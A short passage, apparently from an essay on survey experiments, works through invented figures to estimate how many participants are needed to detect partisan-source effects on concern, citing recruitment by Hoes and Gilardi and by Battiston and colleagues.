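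The experiment would have to be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that an explanation raises concern by 0.25 standard deviations when it comes from the reader's own party and by half as much when it comes from the other party. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.125 difference, researchers would need about 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.125)², or 1,000 people, for each version. Ten groups would need about 10,000 people, slightly fewer than either Hoes and Gilardi or Battiston and colleagues recruited. Testing whether the difference is 0.125 larger among the more knowledgeable half of the sample than among the other half would need about four times as many.
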